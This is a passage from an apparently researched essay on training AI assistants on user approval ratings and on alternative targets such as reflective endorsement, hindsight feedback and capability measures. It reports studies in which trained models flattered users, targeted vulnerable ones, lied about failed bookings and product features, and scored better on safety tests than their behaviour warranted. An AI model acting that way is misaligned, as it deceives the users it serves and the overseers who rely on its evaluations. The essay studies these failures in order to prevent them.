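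The increase in goodbyes shows how a rating can mislead. Users often gave a heart at the end of a conversation they had enjoyed, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Training picked up the association, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had not finished. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The companion apps had the opposite fault of making users feel guilty for leaving, so a developer can't assume that a system trained for approval will go wrong in the same way as one that holds users' attention.

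Han and colleagues chose the love reaction partly because it predicted retention. If a new user's share of love reactions on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that they would still be active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for the same increase in thumbs-ups. But people who like a chatbot may both react warmly and come back, so changing a chatbot's tone to get more love reactions may not bring more users back.

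### Learning whom to mislead

Users differ in what they approve of, and training can exploit the differences. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had a small version of Llama talk to users simulated by other language models, which also rated its replies. They trained it on those ratings and repeated the cycle several times. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in most of the simulated situations.

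| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversation | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | To say the booking had worked, or to question the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
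| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

At first, every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore changed the therapy users so that only 2% rewarded encouragement and the rest preferred sound advice. The assistant learned to encourage the 2% and give everyone else sound advice.

Maximising approval requires targeting each user with the response that user will approve of. If 2 users in 100 approve only of encouragement and 98 only of caution, an assistant that always advises caution gets 98 approvals and one that always encourages gets 2. An assistant that can tell the users apart can respond to each accordingly and get all 100. In the simulation, the vulnerable users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent, but the targeting also emerged without that hint. A long-horizon assistant with memory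 would have many more clues about how a particular person responds.

The safeguards only partly worked. The researchers mixed in conventional safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. It also improved the model's scores on safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. The researchers then tried having another AI model remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the assistant from lying in the booking task, but the assistant learned to talk people out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

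Williams and colleagues designed the situations so that bad behaviour would be rewarded, so we can't infer from their results how often it would emerge among real users. They also trained on conversations of only one or two turns, because training over longer ones was unstable. Their simulation didn't cover the month of reassurance, which is a harder case.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Experiments show that people approve of agreeable advice and that it affects how they handle a conflict. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often AI models take the user's side. They chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, all by writers the community had blamed. On average, the 11 models tested sided with the writer 51% of the time.

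The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly chose which kind of reply each person got. The table shows the estimated effect of getting agreement instead of criticism. Trust is scored from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7.

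| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
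| Intention to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants counted as willing to repair if they wanted to apologise, make things better or change their own behaviour. They also wrote to the other person in the imagined dispute. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one. The supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

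A warm, chatty style made no clear difference to how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. Telling them that a human had written the reply made no clear difference either, although they trusted the advice more if they believed a human wrote it. Labelling advice as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to protect people from flattery. People who thought their adviser was objective were influenced more.

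No group in the comparison got a balanced reply. In the live experiment, the instructions given in the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had one chatbot treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other treat them as unacceptable. Criticism may therefore have made people more willing to apologise, rather than agreement making them less willing. The researchers also asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. All the experiments measured intentions after one reply or conversation, so we don't know whether anyone's relationship suffered.

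The gap in ratings is surprisingly small for such an extreme contrast. Based on the live experiment's figures, if we picked one person from each group at random, the person with the agreeable chatbot would give the higher rating about 59% of the time, counting ties as half. Many people evidently accept criticism, but even a small advantage for agreeableness can steer training if it is consistent across millions of conversations.

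### What users approve of in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so they mainly measured the potential for each outcome.

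An AI model rated each relevant conversation's potential to distort the user's perception of reality, value judgments or actions as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential was most common for distorted perception of reality, such as when the assistant confirmed a user's delusion. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and was rarer for value judgments and actions. These are rough estimates. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

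The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software. In one group of conversations about romantic relationships, users repeatedly asked whether a partner loved them or whether they had handled something well. The assistant often called the partner toxic or manipulative and sometimes told the user to leave. These replies blame the partner, while telling the woman that her partner is tired excuses him, but both kinds of reply let the user avoid checking their version of events against the partner's.

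The researchers also analysed more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

Conversations received far fewer thumbs-ups than average when the transcript showed that the user had acted against their own values or adopted a judgment that wasn't really theirs. Some users had sent a message the assistant wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But users who had come to believe something false because of the assistant still gave more thumbs-ups than average. A later rating can expose bad advice only if the user has discovered that it was bad.

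The contrast is less decisive than it looks because the researchers identified harmful actions partly by looking for regret, which made low ratings in that group almost guaranteed. They also compared different conversations rather than tracking whether the same people gave approving ratings at first and regretful ones later.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the reply that the reward model scored highest. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random. Unlike users' ratings, the reward model's scores did not favour disempowering replies, but selecting by those scores did not make such replies less common either.

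### Where ratings work well

For many tasks, people find out quickly whether an answer was good. A programmer can run the code, and someone looking for a document can open it. If the result is wrong, they can say so in the same conversation, which fits OpenAI's observation that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Software development made up about 40% of the Claude conversations, so ratings could be a sound guide for much of what assistants do.

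Ratings can also be accurate in personal conversations. If a man wants company on the evening after a funeral, helping him feel a little better that night may be most of what an assistant can do, and he is the best judge of whether it succeeded.

The reliability of a rating therefore depends less on the subject than on whether the user can see the relevant result before giving it. Travel booking is a practical task, but the simulated users who believed the assistant's lie would have found out only at the airport. Code can pass every test today and contain a security hole that nobody notices for a year. A developer could give ratings more weight where results appear quickly, but would need to judge this message by message, because a user may ask about a spreadsheet and then about a divorce in the same conversation.

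### How training and testing have changed

The 51% figure comes from models that Cheng and colleagues tested between March and August 2025, and developers have changed their methods since. According to Sharma and colleagues, developers now often train models on artificial examples generated from a written specification or constitution, which sets out how the model should behave. Human feedback is still central. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI reported in the system card, which describes the model and its tests, that it had made "significant advances" in minimising sycophancy.

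Newer checks also rely less on what users say they like. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took de-identified conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final reply to each, and automatically labelled the replies for safety-relevant behaviour. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI built tests around difficult real conversations in which its existing models had not given ideal responses. In its August 2026 update to that model, OpenAI says it keeps monitoring the same categories after launch.

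It should now be harder for OpenAI to accidentally release a version as flattering as the one from April 2025. But the test that replaces the final reply checks only one response, and the GPT-5.6 tests look for content that OpenAI's policies forbid. An assistant that told a worried woman for the thirtieth time that her partner was probably tired would likely pass both.

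## What users endorse on reflection as a target

A woman whose assistant has spent a month telling her that her partner is probably tired may still give the thirtieth reply a thumbs-up. Looking back on the whole year in December, she might wish the assistant had encouraged her to talk to him in January. This later judgment is closer to reflective endorsement, a person's approval of a pattern of use after informed and unhurried consideration. A developer who adopts this target still relies on users to say what is good for them, but asks them after they have had time to reflect, and about more than one reply.

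### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other animals because they have desires about their own desires. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a course summary, explains that an animal may want to eat, but only a person can want to have or lose a desire. Frankfurt's best-known example is an unwilling addict, who craves a drug and wishes he didn't. Another addict takes just as much and is content to be an addict. A third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the craving but no opinion about it.

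Three people might talk to an assistant every night, where one is glad of the habit, one wishes she could stop, and one has never thought about it. Their message logs would look the same, as would records of drug use by three people who differed in the same way. A developer who wants to tell them apart has to ask them how they feel about the habit.

A desire about a desire can be as badly informed as any other. A man may wish he wanted to work eighty hours a week because he doesn't know what it would do to his marriage. Peter Railton's essay "Moral Realism" (1986) therefore adds the condition that the person be fully informed. In a passage quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), Railton imagines giving a person, A, full knowledge of himself and his circumstances, along with faultless reasoning about how to get what he wants. He calls this improved person A+. On his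 view, what is good for A is what A+ "would want his non-idealized self A to want".

Railton makes A+ an adviser to A because the two need different things. A+ knows everything and would have no use for an encyclopedia, but A might. Similarly, a fully informed version of the woman would already know how her partner feels, but might still want the actual woman to ask him.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable because no one could be A+. To compare two lives fairly, A+ has to know what each is like from the inside. If he lives them one after the other, the first changes how the second feels. After decades in a city, he can't experience a secluded village as someone who has known nothing else does. If he instead forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, he will remember judging by a different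 standard in each life and will have to rank the lives by some standard of his own. In a related objection, Connie Rosati (1995) argues that the traits that allow someone to appreciate one life may prevent them from appreciating another, so no single personality can appreciate every life.

Imperfect information can still improve a judgment. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) replies to David Enoch, who asked why anyone who thinks desires make things good should prefer informed desires to actual ones. We check a watch's battery, Enoch argued, only because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If our desires determined what was good, there would be no independent fact for informed desires to track more accurately. Sobel answers that information gives people a more accurate idea of the option they are considering. For example, a woman desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart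 may be picturing a marriage very different from the one she would have.

A developer needs much less than A+, because someone who has tried two versions of an assistant for a month each can say something useful about which they would rather keep. Sobel's 1994 objection matters more over longer periods, because an assistant that has helped to form someone's opinions for five years may have changed the person making the comparison.

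### Reliance in Claude's constitution

Anthropic trains Claude using *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company wants its assistant to behave. The document accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can just write it for them. But if they have said they want to become a better programmer, Claude should not do all the work for them. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

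The document also says Claude should be engaging only in the way "a trusted friend who cares about our wellbeing" is, since people return to such friends for the value they get and not from compulsion. Claude should draw on widely shared views about what makes someone a good presence in another person's life, to avoid imposing its own idea of a good life. Most people think flattery and encouraging isolation are corrosive and moralising is disrespectful.

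The rule about reliance depends on what users would endorse on reflection. Nobody has asked them, so Claude has to predict it during the conversation. A user's stated wish to learn programming is good evidence. But when a woman asks for reassurance at midnight and has never said what she wants from her relationship, Claude has little evidence except what people generally endorse. Askell and colleagues also want people to leave their conversations feeling better off. An honest reply might not leave her feeling better off that night, but could still be the one she would endorse later.

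### Ways of asking

A developer can check such predictions by asking users. The main methods differ in how much time they take and how much of the user's life they cover.

| Measure | Typical question | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey on a single item | Do you want more replies like this? | Few people answer | The effect of thirty similar replies |
| Stated goal | What do you want to be different in six months? | Users have to set goals and update them | Good changes that nobody planned |
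| Rating days later | Did last week's advice help? | Follow-up, and people who don't respond | Harm the user hasn't noticed |
| Regret | Would you make the same choice again? | Waiting for the outcome | Opportunities the user never knew about |
| Comparison of whole trajectories | Which of these two months went better? | Months of private records | Changes in the person comparing |

Single-item surveys are the easiest to collect, but Cunningham and colleagues reported that platforms still receive few answers and have to predict the rest, often poorly. The later measures lose more people to dropout, which affected Anthropic's wellbeing survey, and those who have stopped using an assistant may have the most to report.

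Regret also depends on luck. If an assistant recommends an option with an 80% chance of success, one user in five may regret following good advice. Averaging over many users reduces this problem. Timing is harder to correct for. Research by Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec in the 1990s found that people's recent regrets tend to be about things they did, but that when they look back over their lives, they have more regrets about things they didn't do. If the woman's difficult conversation goes badly, her answers to a survey a week later may count against the assistant that encouraged it, even though ten years later she might regret only having waited so long.

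The goals people report depend on how they are asked, as Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) illustrates. In December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 users in 159 countries about what they hoped for and feared from AI, and Claude then sorted the answers. The largest group, 18.8%, mainly wanted to do better work. Another 13.7% wanted personal change or emotional support, 13.5% wanted help organising their lives, and 11.1% wanted more free time.

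Many people began by talking about productivity, but gave a different answer when the interviewer asked what the extra productivity would make possible. Someone who wanted AI to handle email ultimately wanted more time with family. A worker in Colombia was pleased that finishing tasks faster had let them cook with their mother. A developer who recorded only the first answer might build an assistant that clears the inbox and then suggests more work. But asking about deeper hopes can also encourage people to give a more admirable answer, so the second answer isn't necessarily truer.

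The interviewees were active Claude users who volunteered, and they were asked about their hopes before their fears, which probably made their answers more positive. Even so, some described regrets that thumbs-up ratings would not have revealed. One South Korean user had talked to Claude more after a friendship became strained. The user had found Claude understanding at the time, but now called turning to it a stupid choice because the friendship had ended.

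### Ranking tweets by what people say they want

Asking people what they want to see would change what a system shows them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with people's answers about individual tweets. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter had selected for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said how each made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

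People wanted the tweets chosen by engagement ranking only slightly more than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. They wanted the political tweets it chose less than the recent political ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The tweets it chose also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Yet in Twitter's own experiments, engagement ranking had kept people on the platform longer.

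Milli and colleagues then used the answers to simulate a feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the ten with the highest scores. Compared with Twitter's selection, these tweets were less angry and less partisan, and made people happier.

The drawback was that the feed became less partisan almost entirely by removing tweets from people on the other political side. Tweets attacking the reader's own side became rarer, but tweets attacking the other side remained about as common. So people who could say what they wanted mostly rejected hostility when it was aimed at them. The two feeds also did not differ significantly in how they made readers feel about either side.

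The researchers could largely fix this by choosing the less hostile tweet when a user wanted two equally. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. The method still followed users' answers when they preferred one tweet to another, but the preference for civility in ties came from the researchers.

The simulated feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, and engagement ranking had already selected half of them. Nobody used the feed, so we can't tell how people would have responded to it over months. Answering a question about one tweet in a long survey is more deliberate than clicking, but it leaves little time for reflection. More time might not have removed the partisanship, because reflection helps people resist impulses, and people can be biased in their own favour without being impulsive. A man who has quarrelled with his sister may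 think about it calmly for a week and still prefer an assistant that takes his side.

### Feedback after the consequences

A reader can judge a tweet immediately, but the value of advice depends on what happens next. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which shows a rater the likely consequences of advice before asking for a rating. They compare it with training on immediate ratings:

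immediate rating = how good the user expects the outcome to be

hindsight rating = how good the simulated outcome is

An assistant can raise an immediate rating by giving better advice or by making the user too optimistic. Making the user too optimistic doesn't raise the hindsight rating, because the simulator works out the consequences without relying on the assistant's claims, though it may get them wrong.

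The researchers tested this with an assistant that advises shoppers. It can see the features of three products, but the shopper has to ask about them. A shopper who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys something without a required feature scores −1. Otherwise the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who spends $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scores 0.8.

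Another AI model played the shoppers and chose the better of two conversations, providing 10,000 comparisons for training. It chose right after the shopper's decision when training one version of the assistant, and after learning how the purchase had turned out when training the other. As training on immediate feedback continued, the simulated shoppers became more satisfied while their actual scores fell below zero. In one example, a shopper needed an 8K television and none of the three was 8K. The assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of them were, while the other version admitted that none were.

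Liang and colleagues then tried both versions on 200 people, who rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirements. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
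| Actual score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before participants knew the outcome, their ratings were almost the same whether or not the assistant was deceiving them. The difference afterwards was large, but participants chose from a few set questions, read prepared replies and were not shopping for themselves.

Hindsight was unusually easy to simulate in the shopping task because a table listed every product's features. A simulator has no such table for how someone's partner will respond to a difficult conversation, and it might predict an average partner's response. The researchers acknowledge that complicated, multi-stage situations will need more elaborate simulations. The benefits also carried over unevenly to other tasks. On tests of whether the model made things up, the average score rose from 0.44 before training to 0.50 after training with simulated hindsight, but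 a measure of sycophancy, where lower is better, improved only from 0.685 to 0.667.

*RLHS* also treats the shopper's requirements as unchanging, a limitation that matters more for long-term use. Its equations use one fixed symbol for the user's preferences. An assistant trained this way can't gain by lying about the television's resolution. But if real people gave the ratings, it could still gain by persuading them that nobody needs 8K, because they would be content with the television even after learning exactly what they had bought.

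### An opt-in mode for long-term wellbeing

Personal advice takes effect over months, so a developer would need to evaluate longer periods of use. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that companies should offer at least one widely available mode that they optimise and test for long-term wellbeing. Users would have to opt in, and the ordinary assistant would remain for tasks such as coding, where immediate preferences work reasonably well as a target.

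Users would also choose a role for the assistant. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them when it matters. According to the paper, most assistants currently act as concierges even when people want something else. If a woman asks for the fourth time this week whether a man's short messages mean he has lost interest, a concierge answers again. A coach might point out that she keeps asking and suggest a way to find out. The coach would briefly explain why it was pushing back, citing goals she had stated, and she could overrule it.

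*Position* describes three kinds of signal for training such a mode. The easiest to collect is a score for features of a single reply that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty, inviting them to consider another person's point of view, and offering support without agreeing with everything they say. A developer can score every reply this way, but researchers would first have to show that these features lead to better outcomes.

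A more expensive signal is a model's prediction of how things will turn out, based on the conversation so far. One verdict in December doesn't show which of the woman's three hundred conversations helped, just as platforms can't easily tell which posts brought a user back. A model trained on many such histories could estimate after each conversation whether her prospects had improved. Somebody would still have to decide which outcomes count as good.

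The hardest signal to collect is a comparison of whole trajectories, in which the developer favours a series of conversations that ended in clarity over one that ended in regret. The developer doesn't have to assign credit to each reply, but does have to wait for the outcomes and persuade users to report them. The paper includes no experiment, so we don't know how well any of the signals would work in the proposed mode.

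### Feasibility, privacy and paternalism

*Position* responds to the objection that long-term outcomes are too hard to measure. It agrees that follow-up surveys are sparse and can be biased, but points out that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which also affect people's lives, and that nobody audits those effects. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the present measures are neutral, but it doesn't show that the new ones are accurate enough to train on. The paper's more cautious suggestion, to use follow-ups for testing first and for training only once researchers have validated them, is easier to defend. A large company could easily recruit the few thousand people needed to compare two assistants.

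On privacy, the paper proposes that companies collect as little data as possible and only from people who agree. But it also proposes that the mode look for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, loss of sleep and growing dependence. A system can find these only by tracking someone's most personal conversations over weeks. The user's consent makes this more acceptable, but it can't cover a partner or friend they describe. Running the analysis on the user's device might help, but a developer couldn't then train on it as easily.

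The paternalism objection is that a company that optimises for wellbeing has to decide what wellbeing is, and may then push people towards it. *Position* answers that users would choose the mode, be free to switch it off and see the reasons for any challenge. It admits that defaults and labels could still steer them.

That answer works best when the goal is the user's own. If a man asks an AI coach to stop him from using AI to write his university essays, and it later reminds him of that request, it is enforcing his judgment rather than the company's. The phone users who set themselves daily limits wanted similar help. The answer works less well when the user has set no goal. A coach that has learned to favour considering other people's perspectives will probably encourage a woman to see her partner's side, which is usually good advice but is bad advice if the partner is abusive.

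If the woman can switch the assistant from coach to concierge at midnight, she may lose the coach when she needs it most, but preventing the switch would restrict an adult who knows what she is asking for. A one-day delay, like the one in the phone experiment, would be a reasonable compromise because she could still switch, but not on impulse.

Anthropic's interviews offer some support for giving people a choice of roles. About 11.7% of participants worried that AI was too restrictive or paternalistic, and 10.8% that it was too agreeable. No single amount of pushback would satisfy both groups. But the people who most need a coach may be the least likely to choose one, so a company that offers an opt-in coach should still limit flattery in its ordinary assistant.

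### When the assistant shapes the judgment

A student in Japan told Anthropic's interviewer that Claude seemed to set the boundary between them, and added that "even what I just said doesn't feel like my own opinion". If the student is right, asking users for a more considered answer won't help much, because the assistant may have influenced that answer too.

An assistant could influence how users judge the year they spent with it. Over that year, it affects what they know about their situation and what they regard as normal. They may also use it to think things over, so that a man who wonders whether he uses the assistant too much asks the assistant. It could have these effects without planning to. If a developer trained it on whether users endorsed the year, training would favour whatever behaviour led them to do so, including behaviour that worked by changing their standards.

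In this example, a woman starts the year with a standard of 50, and her endorsement equals the quality of her year minus her standard.

| What the assistant does | Quality of the year | Her standard in December | Endorsement in December | Endorsement by her January standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps her act on her problems | 60 | 50 | +10 | +10 |
| Persuades her that most people have it worse | 50 | 35 | +15 | 0 |

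A developer who used the December figures would choose the assistant that lowered the user's standard. The user's endorsement would be sincere, and she might have reflected for weeks before giving it.

Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* discusses a person who will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single. An assistant that shapes its user's standards could create the reverse problem, in which people endorse whichever assistant they happened to use. If two assistants both had this effect, both would score well on user endorsement, and the scores would not help a developer choose between them.

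Nobody has shown that a year with an assistant has this effect. But Cheng and colleagues found that a single conversation could leave people more convinced that they were right in a dispute. Sharma and colleagues found that people who had come to believe something false because of Claude still tended to approve of the conversation. Even without AI, people endorse hard lives they have got used to.

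Memory can distort people's judgment of an experience even if their standards stay the same. In an experiment published in 1993, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly but stayed unpleasant. Most chose to repeat the longer trial because its better ending had improved their memory of it, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

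People looking back on a year with an assistant are likely to remember a few intense conversations and the last few weeks. A developer who collected endorsements every December could therefore raise them by making the assistant especially warm in November. An assistant with memory could also offer to summarise the year before the person gives their endorsement, but even an accurate summary might leave out the evenings when the person had considered phoning a friend.

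### Protecting the judgment

One remedy is to record people's standards before they start. In January, the woman might write that she wants to have decided about her relationship by the summer, and that she would worry if she stopped seeing her friends. The assistant can't influence these standards if it doesn't help her write them and can't edit them later. By those standards, the second assistant in the example would have gained nothing.

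Recorded standards can also hold people back, as they would have held back the man who learned to love opera. When old and new standards conflict, a developer should therefore find out what changed rather than automatically favour the old ones. Asking users in advance about warning signs as well as goals helps, because few people can predict what they will come to enjoy, but many can say that they would not want to lose touch with their family. People who have already used an assistant for three years can't provide a record from before they began, but they can still make one before a major update.

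Another remedy is to ask after a break. Sobel describes how a careful researcher might find out which ice cream someone likes best. The taster would cleanse their palate between flavours and be equally hungry for each, the researcher would vary the order, and nobody present would know which flavour was which. A developer could copy much of this by giving people two versions of an assistant for a month each, in random order, with a fortnight off after each and no indication of which version was which.

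A break gives habits time to weaken, but users who make a judgment too early in it may mostly be reacting to the discomfort of missing something familiar. Two weeks may be long enough to forget a taste, but it won't undo a year of changed beliefs about one's friends. The break would also deprive some people of help they need, so a developer should make it voluntary and exclude anyone who depends on the assistant for something urgent.

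The remaining option is to compare a user's judgment with someone else's. A friend may notice that the woman has stopped returning calls, which she might not mention herself. But other people have their own interests, and her partner is a poor judge of whether an assistant should have encouraged her to leave him. Asking them would also reveal private matters unless she chose whom to ask.

Developers could compare assistants more systematically by randomly assigning people to use one of two assistants for a year, then having each group judge anonymous accounts of both groups' years. If both groups preferred the lives of people who had used the same assistant, that would be fairly good evidence in that assistant's favour. If each group preferred its own, the assistants had probably changed people's standards, or at least made each group's way of living more familiar to it. A third group who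 had used neither assistant could then judge the same accounts. Without the users' experience, they might not appreciate what the users had learned, but neither assistant would have taught them what to value.

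## What users are able to do as a target

Using an assistant for a year may change users' standards for judging it, so a developer could instead measure what users are able to do. If an assistant persuades the woman with the troubled relationship to expect less, she may endorse the year she spent with it and still be no better at talking to her partner.

### Contentment in bad circumstances

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argue that people adapt to deprivation and report contentment, so satisfaction is a poor measure of how well they are doing. In a 2002 article on health, Sen compared Indian states. People in Kerala lived longest but reported by far the most illness, while people in Bihar died much younger and reported the least. Sen argued that people who grow up surrounded by disease, with few doctors, may take preventable symptoms to be normal.

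Nussbaum described malnourished women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water. She wrote that they felt no anger about this because they knew no other way to live. After a government programme taught them about their situation, they became much more dissatisfied and began to demand clean water and electricity. The programme would count as harmful if satisfaction were the only measure.

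In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster proposed that people unconsciously lower their opinion of something because they can't have it, which spares them frustration. He called this an adaptive preference, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He distinguished it from learning, whose effects should last even if the available options change. If the fox would want the grapes again once the branch was lower, he hadn't learned anything about their taste.

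An assistant could produce sour grapes, or an adaptive preference, by weakening a skill. Suppose a man's assistant has written all his letters for three years. He now finds writing difficult and concludes that it was never worth doing. He would endorse the arrangement if asked. His preference may be adaptive, or he may have learned that he doesn't care for writing. A few writing lessons might help to show which, because an adaptive preference should weaken once writing becomes easy again.

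Contentment in difficult circumstances is not always adaptive in Elster's sense. Many disabled people object when others treat their satisfaction as resignation, and someone with few options can still think carefully about them. An outsider's surprise at what a person says about their own life is not enough evidence to overrule it.

### Functionings and capabilities

Sen uses the term "functionings" for the things a person does or is, such as reading or being well nourished. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something one has reason to value. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may be equally undernourished, and so have the same functioning in this respect, but their capabilities differ because only the first could choose to eat.

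London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, adapt Sen's notation to AI systems:

b = f(x; s, c)

Here x is the person's resources, which can include an AI assistant, c is their characteristics, such as eyesight and skills, and s is the conditions of their society. Each f is a way of using the resources, and b is the resulting set of functionings. An older woman can read library books only if she can get to a library, her eyes are good enough and somebody taught her to read. Her freedom, Q, consists of every b she could achieve by choosing among the resources and uses open to her.

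Sen and Nussbaum disagree about who should decide which capabilities matter. Nussbaum lists ten that she thinks everyone has a right to: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She argues that without a list, the approach can't explain why the freedom to go to school matters more than the freedom to pollute. Sen accepts that particular purposes need lists, but objects to one fixed list drawn up by theorists. He thinks the public should choose and weigh capabilities through open discussion, and should be able to revise its choices. Nussbaum can reply that people who have adapted to deprivation may not bring up the things they lack.

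London and Heidari combine parts of both views. They use basic capabilities such as Nussbaum's to set a minimum, and above it they defer to each person's own plan of life. Adding an option to Q is, by itself, a benefit only in a weak sense. For example, a voice-controlled speaker lets people play music without picking up a phone, which is a small convenience for most of them. A benefit is meaningful if it improves a basic capability or helps someone pursue the life they value. An AI system that helps a man with early cognitive decline plan meals and shop within his budget could do both.

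This standard still depends on reflective endorsement, because a person's plan of life has to express well-informed and considered values. London and Heidari distinguish these values from momentary preferences, which may conflict with them. A developer who adopts the capability target therefore still has to ask users which abilities they want, but can check the result without relying on how pleased users are.

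The model is also limited to a single interaction and treats a person's characteristics as fixed, although London and Heidari note that people develop skills through practice. This matters for long-term use because an assistant that adds to x on the first day may also have changed c by the end of a year, for better or worse.

### Measuring control in bits

Computer scientists have a related idea called empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, give the standard definition, which dates from 2005:

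empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

A is the person's action and S′ is the state of the world afterwards. H measures uncertainty in bits, so I is how much knowing the action reduces our uncertainty about S′. The maximum is over all the ways of dividing probability among the available actions.

Suppose someone can take four actions, each of which leads to a different state. If they choose each action a quarter of the time, there are four equally likely futures, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the action removes all of it, so their empowerment is 2 bits. If two of the actions lead to the same state, only three futures are possible, and the most they can achieve is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If all four lead to the same state, their empowerment is zero. It is also zero if the future depends only on luck.

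An assistant can try to increase a person's empowerment without knowing what the person wants. Du and colleagues imagine a robot that controls four doors. One is too small for the person to get through, and two of the others lead to the same place. Opening the small door, or the second of the two that lead to the same place, would not increase the person's empowerment, so two open doors are enough.

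In a simulation that tested the idea, heavy blocks hemmed in a person on all four sides, and an assistant could move the blocks. An assistant that guessed between two possible goals, one of them correct, always succeeded, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. When neither candidate was the real goal, the success rate fell to 55%, because the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The empowerment assistant always succeeded, but the person took 4.8 steps. If an assistant understands a request, it should usually just help with it. Empowerment is more useful when the assistant is likely to guess wrong.

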